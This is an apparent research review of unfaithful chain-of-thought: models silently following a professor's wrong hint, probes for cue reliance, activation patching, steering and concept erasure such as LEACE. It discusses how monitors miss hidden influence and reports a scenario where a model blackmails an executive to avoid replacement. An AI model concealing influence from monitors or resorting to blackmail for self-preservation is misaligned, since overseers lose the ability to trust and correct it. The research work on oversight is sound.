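They had the model answer MMLU questions 100 times with a professor's wrong suggestion and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the suggestion raised the rate of the suggested answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one response by hand that gave the suggested answer but never mentioned the professor. They then placed the first sentence of its reasoning after the same question without the suggestion, and let the model finish the response 100 times. They repeated this with the first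 two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. Each step estimates

T(i) = P(cued option | question without the cue, first i sentences of the reasoning)

T(0) is the rate without any transplanted text. The new prompt doesn't mention the professor, so he can affect the answer only through the sentences the model wrote when the prompt did mention him. If his opinion had changed the answer without changing the reasoning, T would stay near T(0) until the transplanted text included an answer. If one misleading sentence had caused most of the effect, T would jump at that sentence.

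In most cases T rose gradually. The transplanted sentences made the suggested answer more likely, and the model usually didn't go back and correct them. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". As a model reasons, it repeatedly chooses which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to check an earlier step. The professor's opinion slightly biases many of these choices, and the biases add up. One sign of this is that the word "Wait", which these models often write before reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a suggestion. A model that reconsiders less is more likely to stay with a weak argument, even if it never writes a deferential sentence.

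The gradual rise is partly due to how the responses were selected. Every chosen response ended with the suggested answer, so T had to be high by the last sentences. Reasoning that reached the same wrong answer by an ordinary mistake might produce a similar curve. The experiment shows convincingly that reasoning can push the model toward the cued option without mentioning the cue, but not how much of that push came from the professor's suggestion. It also covers only one model and 40 questions, which were chosen because the cue worked on them.

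Decisions about people show similar effects. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed single details in job, loan and university applications and looked for those that affected the models' decisions without being cited in their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence presented them as members of a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where that sentence changed the decision. For two otherwise identical applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, so a reader can only see the bias by comparing them.

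In *Thought Branches*, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the name and email address. In a statistical model, the kinds of sentences in its reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between a Black woman's name and a white man's. This analysis is correlational and covers eight résumés, but it fits the idea that unmentioned information changes which considerations a model brings up.

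### Ideas that come back after deletion

One can test whether a deferential sentence matters by deleting it and letting the model continue. But if the model expresses the same idea again a few sentences later, an unchanged answer is little evidence of whether the idea mattered. For example, after one deletes "the professor is probably right", the model may write "an expert would know this".

*Thought Branches* measures this tendency as resilience. The procedure removes a sentence, has the model write a new continuation from that point, and finds the sentence in it closest in meaning to the original. If the match is close enough, the procedure removes that sentence too and repeats. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives.

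To measure the idea's effect, Macar and colleagues then use only continuations in which it never returns:

effect = D(outcomes when the idea is absent throughout ‖ outcomes when the sentence is present)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. In the scenario used here, a model learns that a company plans to replace it and can blackmail an executive to prevent this. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds. Removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail, with an effect of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects.

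A stated motive can thus be easy to remove and have almost no effect on what the model does. It is not yet known whether the same is true of "I will go with the professor", because Macar and colleagues measured resilience in the blackmail scenario, not on questions with cues. This sentence may well differ because it also commits the model to a choice, which makes it more like a plan than a general remark about survival.

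Inserting sentences into a model's reasoning can be as misleading as deleting them. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail and whistleblowing by adding expressions of doubt or ethical concern to the reasoning. They pasted in sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context. For comparison, they resampled the next sentence many times at the same point and chose versions with the intended meaning. The pasted-in sentences mostly had effects near zero. The resampled ones had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour.

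This is probably because a pasted sentence often doesn't fit what the model has just written, so the model ignores it or argues against it and returns to its earlier position. In the blackmail scenario, 24% to 28% of the pasted sentences got no reaction in the surrounding text, compared with 11% of the resampled ones. Content may also explain part of the difference, since a doubt that the model writes itself may refer to the specific plan, while a pasted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything.

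For the same reason, the transplant experiment may understate the professor's influence. It also places text in a context where the model didn't generate it, so the model may not follow all of the transplanted argument. But a long, continuous passage probably fits its new context better than a single transplanted sentence would.

Before building a steering vector, a developer could use resampling to test how much deferential sentences matter. Researchers have also used this method to suppress models' talk of being tested. The developer would take responses that contain a deferential sentence, resample from just before it, and keep only the continuations that express no deference. If the model still picks the cued option about as often, the sentences were mostly a report of the cue's influence. If it picks the option much less often, they were probably part of how the influence worked. The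 filter could also favour continuations in which the model rejected the professor for other reasons, so the developer should compare the kept continuations with resampled ones that do express deference.

### Whether a deference vector can reach the silent bias

Judging by Duszenko's anchors, a vector built only from explicit deference may miss much of what changes the answer. The transplant results add to the problem, because the cue's unmentioned influence may lie in an omitted check or a selectively chosen fact, which leaves no single sentence to collect for a contrast set.

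Sorting texts by wording alone would make this worse, because responses that follow the cue silently contain no deferential wording and would join the independent group. By Young's stricter rule, that could apply to nearly half of the answers that the professor cue changed. Subtracting the resulting vector would push the model toward a group that includes silent cue-following, which a reader can't see. MONICA avoids this mistake by sorting responses by their answers first.

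The same vector might also weaken the silent bias, if open statements and biased arguments both come from one tendency to side with the professor. Steering at every token would then suit a bias that acts through many small choices. The spoken vector of Fel and colleagues gives this idea some support, but only from short replies in which a silent bias had little room to build up.

The reply is less convincing for MONICA, whose probe may not react to silent responses and would then leave them with the weakest push.

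To test this directly with the transplant method, a developer would generate reasoning with the cue present and the steering on, select responses that don't mention the cue, and move increasingly long portions of them to a prompt without the cue or the steering. The sample should include responses with any final answer, because selecting only those that end with the cued option would itself raise that option's rate. If the steered text raises the rate of the cued option as much as unsteered text that doesn't mention the cue, the reasoning is still biased toward that option. The developer could also check whether "Wait" becomes as common in the steered reasoning as it is without a cue.

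Even if steering does weaken the silent bias, hidden cue following can increase, as in the mixed outcome of the first section's invented example. The unsteered model there followed the cue openly in 300 answers and silently in 200. Suppose that steering stops a share r of the silent cases from following the cue and turns a share m of the open cases into silent ones. The number of silent cases is then

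200 × (1 − r) + 300 × m

The number of silent cases falls below 200 only if m is less than two thirds of r. If steering removes the cue's influence in 30% of the silent cases, the total still rises if steering hides that influence in more than 20% of the open ones. If it hides the influence in half of the open ones, the total rises from 200 to 290.

Measuring r and m requires sampling many responses to each question, both before and after steering. A model that silently follows a cue in one response may mention or ignore it in the next, so some silent cases would disappear in a new sample even without steering. A second set of unsteered responses would show how many cases disappear this way.

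## Reading cue reliance from activations when the text is silent

When a cue changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, its influence still passes through the model's activations, because the model computes every word from them. Depending on what it has learned to detect, a probe might therefore find influence that a reader would miss, and help show whether steering against deference removed the influence or only hid it.

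### Presence, reliance and acknowledgment

A probe could detect at least three facts about a cue. Cue presence means that the prompt contains a professor's opinion favoring answer B. Reliance means that the model's answer would have been different without this opinion. Acknowledgment means that the model mentions the opinion in its reasoning, or is about to.

Only reliance bears directly on whether steering removed the cue's influence, because reliance should disappear if the influence is gone and remain if it is only hidden. A model that considers and rejects the professor's view still represents it, so the cue can be present in the activations even after its influence is completely removed. Acknowledgment can decrease in either case.

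Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, found that a cue's presence is much easier to detect than a model's reliance on it. They gave three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with no cue, then with a cue pointing to each option in turn. For the expert and metadata cues, they dropped every response whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". Their probe, applied at the end of the reasoning, still identified the option the cue had pointed to with over 86% accuracy in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Accuracy was high even when the model had not followed the cue, so this kind of probe can detect a cue that did not influence the model.

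In one setting, where Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions that came with an expert's suggestion, this accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the suggested option as it approaches its answer. Some of the late rise may come from the model preparing to write a letter that often matches the cue.

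To study reliance, they used only responses that gave the cued option and trained probes to distinguish answers the cue had changed from answers the model would have given anyway. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, which read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The margin was small for Llama and larger for the other two models. Probes applied before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5 nano. The activations do seem to contain information about reliance that GPT-5 nano couldn't get from the text, though a stronger monitor might close the gap.

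### How question difficulty can look like reliance

Models tend to follow cues more often on questions that are hard for them. A probe that only recognises hard questions would therefore predict reliance fairly well without detecting anything about the cue.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be in Mirtaheri and Belkin's design. Suppose every question has four options and is asked once with each option cued. The model keeps its own answer on half of the questions, the easy ones, and follows any cue on the other half, the hard ones. Each easy question then produces one response that gives the cued option, when the cue matches the model's own answer. Each hard question produces four, and the cue changed the answer in three of them. The usual score for a probe, AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a random changed answer above a random unchanged one, with ties counting half.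 A probe that detected only whether a question was hard would rank the changed answer higher in half of these comparisons and tie in the rest, so it would score 0.75.

Angdembay and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B mathematics problems, then asked again about the ones each model got wrong, with a user suggesting the correct answer. They kept the responses in which the model switched to this answer without mentioning the user, and compared them with responses to problems the model had solved alone. Before collecting activations, they removed the user's suggestion from the prompt so the probe couldn't detect it there.

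Probes on the completed reasoning scored 0.752 for Llama and 0.835 for Qwen. Probes on the question alone scored 0.646 and 0.664, about half as far above chance. For Qwen, a classifier using the text of the reasoning reached 0.751. The labels were also noisy. When the models tried once more without the hint, they solved 59% of the problems whose answers the hint had supposedly changed, so many of those changes could have been luck.

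Difficulty probably doesn't explain everything, though. Angdembay and colleagues applied the Llama probe to wrong answers whose reasoning human annotators had labelled faithful or unfaithful. The Llama probe averaged 0.616 across layers, while the question-only probe averaged 0.413. Something other than difficulty seems to have transferred to these answers, but nobody has identified it, and the equivalent Qwen probe failed this test.

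### A model with no written reasoning to read

Latent reasoning leaves no text to monitor, because the model replaces its written steps with a few vectors that it feeds back into itself. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (August 2026) compared it with ordinary written reasoning in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* They used versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One answered directly, one wrote out its steps, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, used six latent vectors each. CODI learned to imitate written reasoning as a whole, while SIM-CoT also learned to match each vector to a written step.

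The cue was a user's guess, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". Ferreira and colleagues counted a response as reliant if adding the guess changed the answer to match it. They always made the guess correct. With a wrong guess, a matching answer would almost always be reliant, and a monitor could detect reliance just by comparing the answer with the guess.

Several of the models made little use of the guess at first. CODI's accuracy on mathematics even fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt included the right answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four versions on examples with hints until they gave the right answer more than 90% of the time when the user supplied it. They saved copies during training to cover different levels of reliance.

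The table gives average AUROC for two monitors: a language model fine-tuned to detect reliance from the question, the hint and any text the monitored model wrote, and a probe on the activations at the answer. The figures outside the last column are calculated from the published scores on new datasets and the published drops, so they may be off by 0.01.

| Type of reasoning | Mathematics, text monitor | Mathematics, probe | Common sense, text monitor | Common sense, probe | Common sense, probe on a new dataset |
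|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

A baseline rule that flagged every answer matching the hint scored between 0.56 and 0.74. The probes beat this on both tasks, with or without written reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that reliance can still be recovered from internal states, and that the task matters more than the type of reasoning. But on common-sense questions from a new dataset, the SIM-CoT probe performed close to chance.

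Question difficulty is a severe confound in this design. By the end of training, the models accepted the correct hint almost every time, so "relied on the hint" meant nearly the same as "would have got this question wrong alone". The first row of the table suggests how well a monitor can score from difficulty alone. For the model that wrote no reasoning, the text monitor was given only the question, the hint and the answer, yet it scored 0.87 on mathematics, not far below the probe. On common-sense questions the gap was much wider (0.71 against 0.94), so the activations held information that the text did not. That information could be a trace of the hint's effect or the model's own uncertainty about the question. A probe on the same model's activations for the question without the hint would help distinguish these.

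Another control indicates that, when there was reasoning to read, the text monitor relied on spotting contradictions between the reasoning and the answer. On mathematics, the final answer contradicted the last written calculation in 79% of reliant responses and 4% of the others. For example, the model would calculate 80 and then answer 60. On common-sense questions, the reasoning did not mention the chosen option in 26% of reliant responses and 7% of the others. When Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in reliant common-sense responses with reasoning from random other questions, the monitor's average score rose from 0.68 to 0.82. Contradictions are rarer when a model can find plausible support for several options, so a professor's hint on a question about history or moral judgement is probably closer to the common-sense case.

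The study also covers only one small model, which was deliberately trained to rely on hints. It is decent evidence that a probe can work without readable reasoning, but weaker evidence about how an ordinary model represents a misleading professor.

### Comparing the probe with the model's own account

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared a probe's predictions of reliance on a hint with what the model acknowledged in the same responses. They added a misleading hint to MMLU questions and labelled the model as influenced if the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by more than a set threshold. This label can include cases where the hinted answer became more likely but the model didn't choose it, which a count of changed answers would miss. They trained the probe to predict the label from activations at the last token of the hint, before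 any reasoning. A larger model then judged whether the reasoning revealed that the first model had relied on the hint.

The probe indicated reliance on the hint in 38% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 39% from Gemma 2 9B. Only 29% and 23% of those responses, respectively, acknowledged this reliance in their reasoning. False positives from the probe would lower these rates, because they add responses in which there was no reliance to acknowledge. Question difficulty may also affect these results, because the probe reads activations from after the model has seen the question.

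Qwen3-8B's results are a reason not to treat the probe as ground truth. The probe and the reasoning both indicated reliance in 3.7% of its responses, but in another 9.0% only the reasoning did. The probe may have missed those cases, the judge may have misread the text, or the model may have reported an influence that wasn't there.

Hong and colleagues then trained the models with a reward for agreement between the probe and the reasoning. On the hint task, the models learned to report their existing strategy and kept using it. Similarly, when Nguyen and colleagues steered a model toward mentioning cues, acknowledgment changed much more than cue following. The training result is better evidence that acknowledgment and cue following are separable than a correlation between probes is, because the training changed one of them.

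*Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal*, a write-up on two OLMo models, reports partly separate directions for a hint's influence and its acknowledgment. Its author calls the work rushed and observational, and had not yet tested whether question difficulty explains the influence probe's results.

### Commitment that builds as the model writes

A probe on the prompt may come too early to detect reliance that forms during the reasoning. Duszenko's work on sycophantic anchors, first posted in January 2026, is relevant here. It covers four reasoning models, including the DeepSeek model discussed earlier, and over 200,000 continuations. Duszenko also identified correct anchors, sentences that raise the chance of a correct answer by at least 50 percentage points. Linear probes distinguished the two kinds of anchor with 74% to 85% balanced accuracy,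 which weights both classes equally, so chance is 50%.

The table's middle columns show how well probes predicted a sycophantic anchor from the end of the prompt and detected it at the anchor itself. The last two columns, from Duszenko's fuller account, compare a probe with a classifier that used only word frequencies. They use a looser definition of an anchor (a change of 20 points).

| Model | Sycophantic or correct anchor | End of prompt | At the anchor | Probe, looser definition | Word frequencies, looser definition |
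|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.6% | 55.1% | 72.9% | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 79.3% | 66.7% | 78.4% | 67.2% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.1% | 63.2% | 74.1% | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 73.8% | 68.3% | 76.8% | 75.2% | 72.3% |

Accuracy rose in every model between the prompt and the anchor, by 8.5 to 17.8 points, and fastest over the last few tokens. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds during the reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it. The rise supports the first claim. But accuracy was already 63% to 68% at the end of the prompt, which is not that close to chance, and Mirtaheri and Belkin could also predict changed answers before the reasoning began. The prompt more likely creates a tendency that the reasoning then strengthens.

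Duszenko partly controlled for difficulty by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in more than half of ten attempts without pressure. This excludes questions the model can't answer, but those that remain still range from six correct answers to ten, and a model is probably easier to sway on questions it got right only six times.

This evidence is less helpful for reasoning that never mentions the cue. The word "user" was ten times as common in sycophantic anchors as in correct ones, and the probe used activations from after the model had written each sentence. Word frequencies did better than the probe in Falcon and about as well in the larger Qwen. Activations had a large advantage only in the Llama model. Repeating the analysis on anchors that don't refer to the user or the suggestion would show how much of that advantage remains.

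The anchors also measure how much the answer depends on a sentence in the reasoning while the user's suggestion stays in the prompt. An ordinary mistake in that sentence could affect the answer in the same way. Connecting an anchor to the suggestion would require putting the same reasoning in a prompt without the suggestion, as in the transplant experiment of *Thought Branches*.

### Seven searches for the professor's influence

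Even an accurate reliance probe may find something that steering cannot remove, because a model can represent a fact without using it. Angdembay and colleagues therefore claim only that their signal is decodable. Testing what the model uses requires changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

In November 2026, Li and colleagues tried this with a cue in which a Stanford professor endorsed a wrong option. DeepSeek-14B gave the professor's answer on 112 of 398 questions. In 48 of those cases it had answered correctly without the cue, so the cue was the likely cause. An outside monitor with the answer key identified every changed answer in a balanced set of 22 cases. A rule based only on the final answer did too, so we can't learn anything about the reasoning from the monitor's success.

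Li and colleagues then ran seven tests to find where the influence acts. In each, they copied activations from the run without the cue into the run with it and calculated

R = (m_patched − m_cued) / (m_plain − m_cued)

Here m is how strongly the model favours the correct option over the professor's. R is 1 if the copied activations fully restore the original preference and 0 if they do nothing. A place in the model that carried the professor's influence should have a higher R when the cue had changed the answer than when it hadn't. A scan of six layers and 24 token positions found candidates, but they failed when patched together and when tested on cases that weren't used to select them. None of the other tests isolated a compact cause either.

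These failures don't rule out such a place, partly because R can mislead. Suppose the cue moves m from 4 to −4 in a changed case and from 4 to 3.5 in a control. A patch that adds 2 to m in both restores a quarter of the first difference (R = 0.25) and four times the second, which the researchers' method caps at R = 1. The control then appears to respond more strongly, even though the patch changed m by the same amount in both cases. Li and colleagues warn against reading their negative differences as a sign of a weaker mechanism.

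They also call the correlation of 0.006 between acknowledgment and R inconclusive, partly because the sample has only 30 cases. The pooled figure combines a positive correlation of 0.58 among the nine changed cases with a negative one among the 21 controls, and both groups are too small to interpret. Selecting only cases with R of at least 0.5 also narrowed the range of R, which makes any link harder to detect.

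The professor's influence may be spread over many places, which would fit the gradual bias found in *Thought Branches*, or the tests may not have been sensitive enough to detect it. If the influence is spread out, a single vector may remove only part of it. A developer could build a vector from a reliance probe instead of from deferential sentences, but would still have to measure the cue effect to know whether the vector worked.

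That measurement is also the only way to check the probe on a steered model, because the probe's labels come from comparing answers with and without the cue, and steering can change how activations relate to answers. The same is true of probes that researchers fit after erasing a concept or suppressing a model's talk of being tested. Once checked, a reliance probe would be most useful in deployment, where a model usually answers each question only once, so nobody knows what it would have said without the cue.

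## What concept erasure removes and what it leaves

If a model's activations contain traces of a cue that its reasoning never mentions, a developer could try to delete them. Concept erasure tries to do this by changing the activations so that a chosen class of probes can no longer detect a property in them. Steering is weaker because it can change a model's answers while leaving the information about the cue in place. Most erasure methods only prevent the simplest probes from detecting that information.

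### Three ways to move an activation

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, the standard method for hiding a concept from linear probes. The method resembles steering. Let v again be the average deferential activation minus the average independent one. Subtraction, projection and LEACE can all move an activation h along v, and they differ only in how far they move it.

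| Operation | New activation | Distance moved along v |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | h − αv | The same for every activation |
| Projection | h − [(v·h) / (v·v)] v | Just enough to leave no component along v |
| LEACE | h − [v·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / (v·Σ⁻¹v)] v | Depends on everything in h that varies together with v |

Here μ is the average of all activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together.

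Subtraction moves every activation by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between them. If h_cued and h_plain are the activations at the same token with and without the professor in the prompt, then

(h_cued − αv) − (h_plain − αv) = h_cued − h_plain

This holds at the layer where the developer steers, provided that the text so far is otherwise the same and no earlier steering has affected it. A probe fitted before steering will give a lower deference score, as the calculation for MONICA's drift score showed. But raising the probe's constant term by α(w·v), where w is its weight vector, is enough to restore its original performance exactly.

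Steering can still change what the model does because the later layers, like the old probe, were trained on unsteered activations and are not refitted afterwards. A refitted probe that succeeds therefore shows that the information is still available at that layer, but it doesn't show that the rest of the model still uses it in the same way.

MONICA is a partial exception because it pushes deferential activations further than independent ones, which may bring the two groups closer together. But it doesn't guarantee that the groups will meet, and a strong push could move the deferential group past the independent one.

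Belrose and colleagues proved that an operation of the form Ph + b, where P is a matrix, hides a two-group concept from all linear probes if and only if Pv = 0, where v is the difference between the two groups' averages. Subtraction leaves P as the identity matrix, so Pv = v and the concept stays readable. Projecting out v meets the condition, but projecting out the direction of a probe's weights usually doesn't, because the two directions are rarely the same. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one projection along a difference of averages hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 projections along the weights of successive probes. A developer who already has a steering vector for deference could therefore project it out instead of subtracting it, which would hide deference from linear probes at one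 layer, on the texts used to compute the vector.

The general LEACE formula also covers concepts with more than two values:

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P, which here stands for a different matrix, then picks out the directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the original activations removes all their covariance with the concept.

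The condition Pv = 0 means that both groups have the same average activation. A linear probe's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average activation. Under any convex loss, including those usually used to train probes, the probe's loss is therefore at least as high as it would be if every activation were replaced by its group's average. When the two averages are equal, this replacement makes all activations identical, so the probe can do no better than making the same guess every time.

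Among the operations of the form Ph + b that satisfy this condition, LEACE changes the activations least, as measured by the mean squared distance between old and new. This holds for any distance defined by an inner product, including those that weight some directions more than others. But even a small edit can have a large effect on a model's behaviour.

### A small example

Suppose an activation has three coordinates. The first is 2 if the model is deferring and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the user named option B and 0 if the user named A. The third is 1 if the model is about to answer B and 0 if it is about to answer A. The model defers when its answer matches the user's, so the activation stores deference twice, in the first coordinate and in whether the other two match. (A mismatch is the exclusive-or of the two.) The four combinations of user's option and model's answer are equally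 common.

| Case | Original | After subtracting v | After projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defers: user A, model A | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Defers: user B, model B | (2, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Independent: user A, model B | (0, 0, 1) | (−2, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Independent: user B, model A | (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

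The deferential cases average (2, 0.5, 0.5) and the independent ones average (0, 0.5, 0.5), so the difference v is (2, 0, 0). A probe fitted before the subtraction classifies a case as deferential when its first coordinate exceeds 1. After v is subtracted from every case, that probe classifies none as deferential, but a refitted probe with a threshold of −1 classifies every case correctly.

After projection or LEACE, the first coordinate is the same in all four cases, and the deferential and independent cases have the same average. A linear probe trained in the usual way gives every case a 50% chance of being deferential. But a nonlinear probe can still detect deference perfectly by subtracting the third coordinate from the second and squaring the result, which gives 0 for every deferential case and 1 for every independent one.

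The linear guarantee covers convex losses but not raw accuracy. A linear rule that predicts deference only when the last two coordinates add up to less than 0.5 gets three of the four cases right. Ordinary training would not find this rule, but a direct search for high accuracy might.

### From repeated projection to LEACE

In early work on word vectors, researchers tried to remove gender bias by projecting out a hand-picked direction, such as the difference between "he" and "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) recount in *Null It Out* that Gonen and Goldberg later found such methods only covered up the bias.

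Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe for the concept, projects out the direction the probe uses, and repeats with a new probe until no linear probe succeeds. One round is rarely enough because other directions usually carry part of the same information. After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear probe's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The labels came from each word's position along the line from "he" to "she", so even a linearly defined concept can leave nonlinear traces.

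In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an older language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, relies on a given property. They used INLP to erase the property from the model's activations, then checked whether it got worse at predicting words. The table covers five of the six properties they erased from the last layer. Before erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

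| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

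A probe could easily detect where phrases begin from that layer (always guessing the more common answer would score 59%), but erasing this information did not worsen the model's word predictions, so the model did not need it there for that task. Across all six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much erasure worsened the predictions, although six is too few for a reliable correlation.

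In the last row, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing as many at random was almost as damaging, so little of the drop can be attributed to grammar.

Kumar and colleagues identified a problem that a comparison with random directions can't detect. Their proof that probes can use features that merely accompany a concept has consequences for erasure, because INLP removes whatever the probe uses. Suppose that one coordinate, m, contains what the model needs for its task, that another, p, contains the concept, and that the probe weights them equally. Projecting out the probe's direction turns (m, p) into

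((m − p)/2, (p − m)/2)

After the first round of erasure, a classifier that used only the first coordinate, and so ignored the concept, depends on the concept. Later rounds can't undo this, and enough of them can remove all the information in the activation. In an extreme case, the first round removes only task information and leaves the concept untouched. When Kumar and colleagues tested INLP, it removed more task information as the correlation between the task and the concept increased, until the classifier was guessing at random.

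A drop in performance after INLP is therefore weak evidence that the model used the concept, as Kumar and colleagues point out about amnesic probing. Elazar and colleagues partly addressed this problem by giving the erased labels back to the model and retraining the part after the edit. Word prediction recovered to 97% for coarse parts of speech, which suggests that the missing labels explain that drop. For grammatical relations, it recovered to only 74%.

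LEACE avoids much of this damage because it uses averages instead of trained probes. To erase parts of speech from BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360. When the concept was erased from one layer at a time, INLP did the most harm at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so an experimenter with only INLP would have been wrong about where the model uses parts of speech.

In a larger test, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. This raised LLaMA 7B's error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while an older linear method raised it to 3.24. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Both methods that targeted parts of speech achieved linear erasure and removed equally many directions, so the size of a behavioural effect depends heavily on what else an eraser disturbs.

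### A fixed reader and a retrained one

LEACE's results on short biographies are a warning about steering. Belrose and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from BERT's activations, and measured how differently it treated men and women within the same profession. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after they erased gender, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased activations.

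The original classifier could not use the gender information that remained after erasure, but the retrained classifier learned to use it. The later layers of a language model start out like the original classifier. If a developer kept training the model with an erasure or steering vector in place, those layers could adapt as the retrained classifier did and restore the cue's influence.

Although the retrained classifier was linear, it could still treat men and women differently because LEACE gives them the same average representation over the whole dataset, but not within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed that gender could still be detected among nurses even when it was hidden in the dataset as a whole.

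He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if a concept and a task are correlated, no edit can hide the concept from linear probes both overall and within each task label without destroying all linear information about the task. In their chest X-ray example, patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable from image activations among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure looked successful when all patients were tested together, because detection did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone.

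In experiments with misleading cues, deference and wrong answers also tend to occur together. Erasing deference from the whole set may leave it detectable among the wrong answers, where a developer most needs to remove it. He and colleagues offer a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each task label. It preserves more information about the task, but deliberately leaves whatever the task label reveals about the concept.

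### Erasing what nonlinear probes can find

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 also try to make a concept unreadable to nonlinear probes. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) looks for a projection that gives the two groups the same distribution, not just the same average. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) trains an encoder to reduce the statistical dependence between the activations and the concept, with or without task labels that specify what to keep. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder together with a decoder, which is trained to rebuild the original activation from the erased one and the concept label, so the erased activation has to keep everything except the concept.

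The table shows how well new nonlinear probes recovered gender from BERT's activations on biographies, and how well classifiers still recognised the profession. Always guessing the more common gender scores about 53.5%.

| Method | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, strict setting | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, milder setting | 55.9% | 65.5% |
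| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

The rows come from two studies with different probes, so small differences mean little. But erasing gender now clearly removes less of the information about professions. In 2025, bringing gender prediction close to chance meant losing a large part of that information, while the newest method loses about 6 points. Some loss is probably unavoidable because profession and gender are correlated.

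Simai and colleagues also prove that their method removes a concept completely if the decoder rebuilds every activation perfectly and the erased activation is fully independent of the concept. Training doesn't guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, but gender is not independent of profession, nor is deference independent of the model's choice of answer.

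The most relevant results are in *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), which erased sycophancy and other concepts from 13 language models. After erasure with LEACE, a new nonlinear probe still identified sycophancy with 69.3% accuracy on average, compared with 56.0% for always guessing the more common label. Its accuracy was at chance in four models, 61.3% in Gemma-3 12B, and 92.0% in Mistral-7B. So some models store sycophancy much like deference in the three-coordinate example, partly as a difference in averages and partly in another form.

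That other form was fairly simple. When Avitan and colleagues removed two more directions, along which the spread of sycophantic and other activations differed most, the probe's average accuracy fell to 56.3%. INLP, which removes more directions than LEACE, also brought the probe's accuracy to within half a point of chance in Mistral. The smallest edit that defeats linear probes can therefore leave far more information for a nonlinear probe than a slightly larger edit would.

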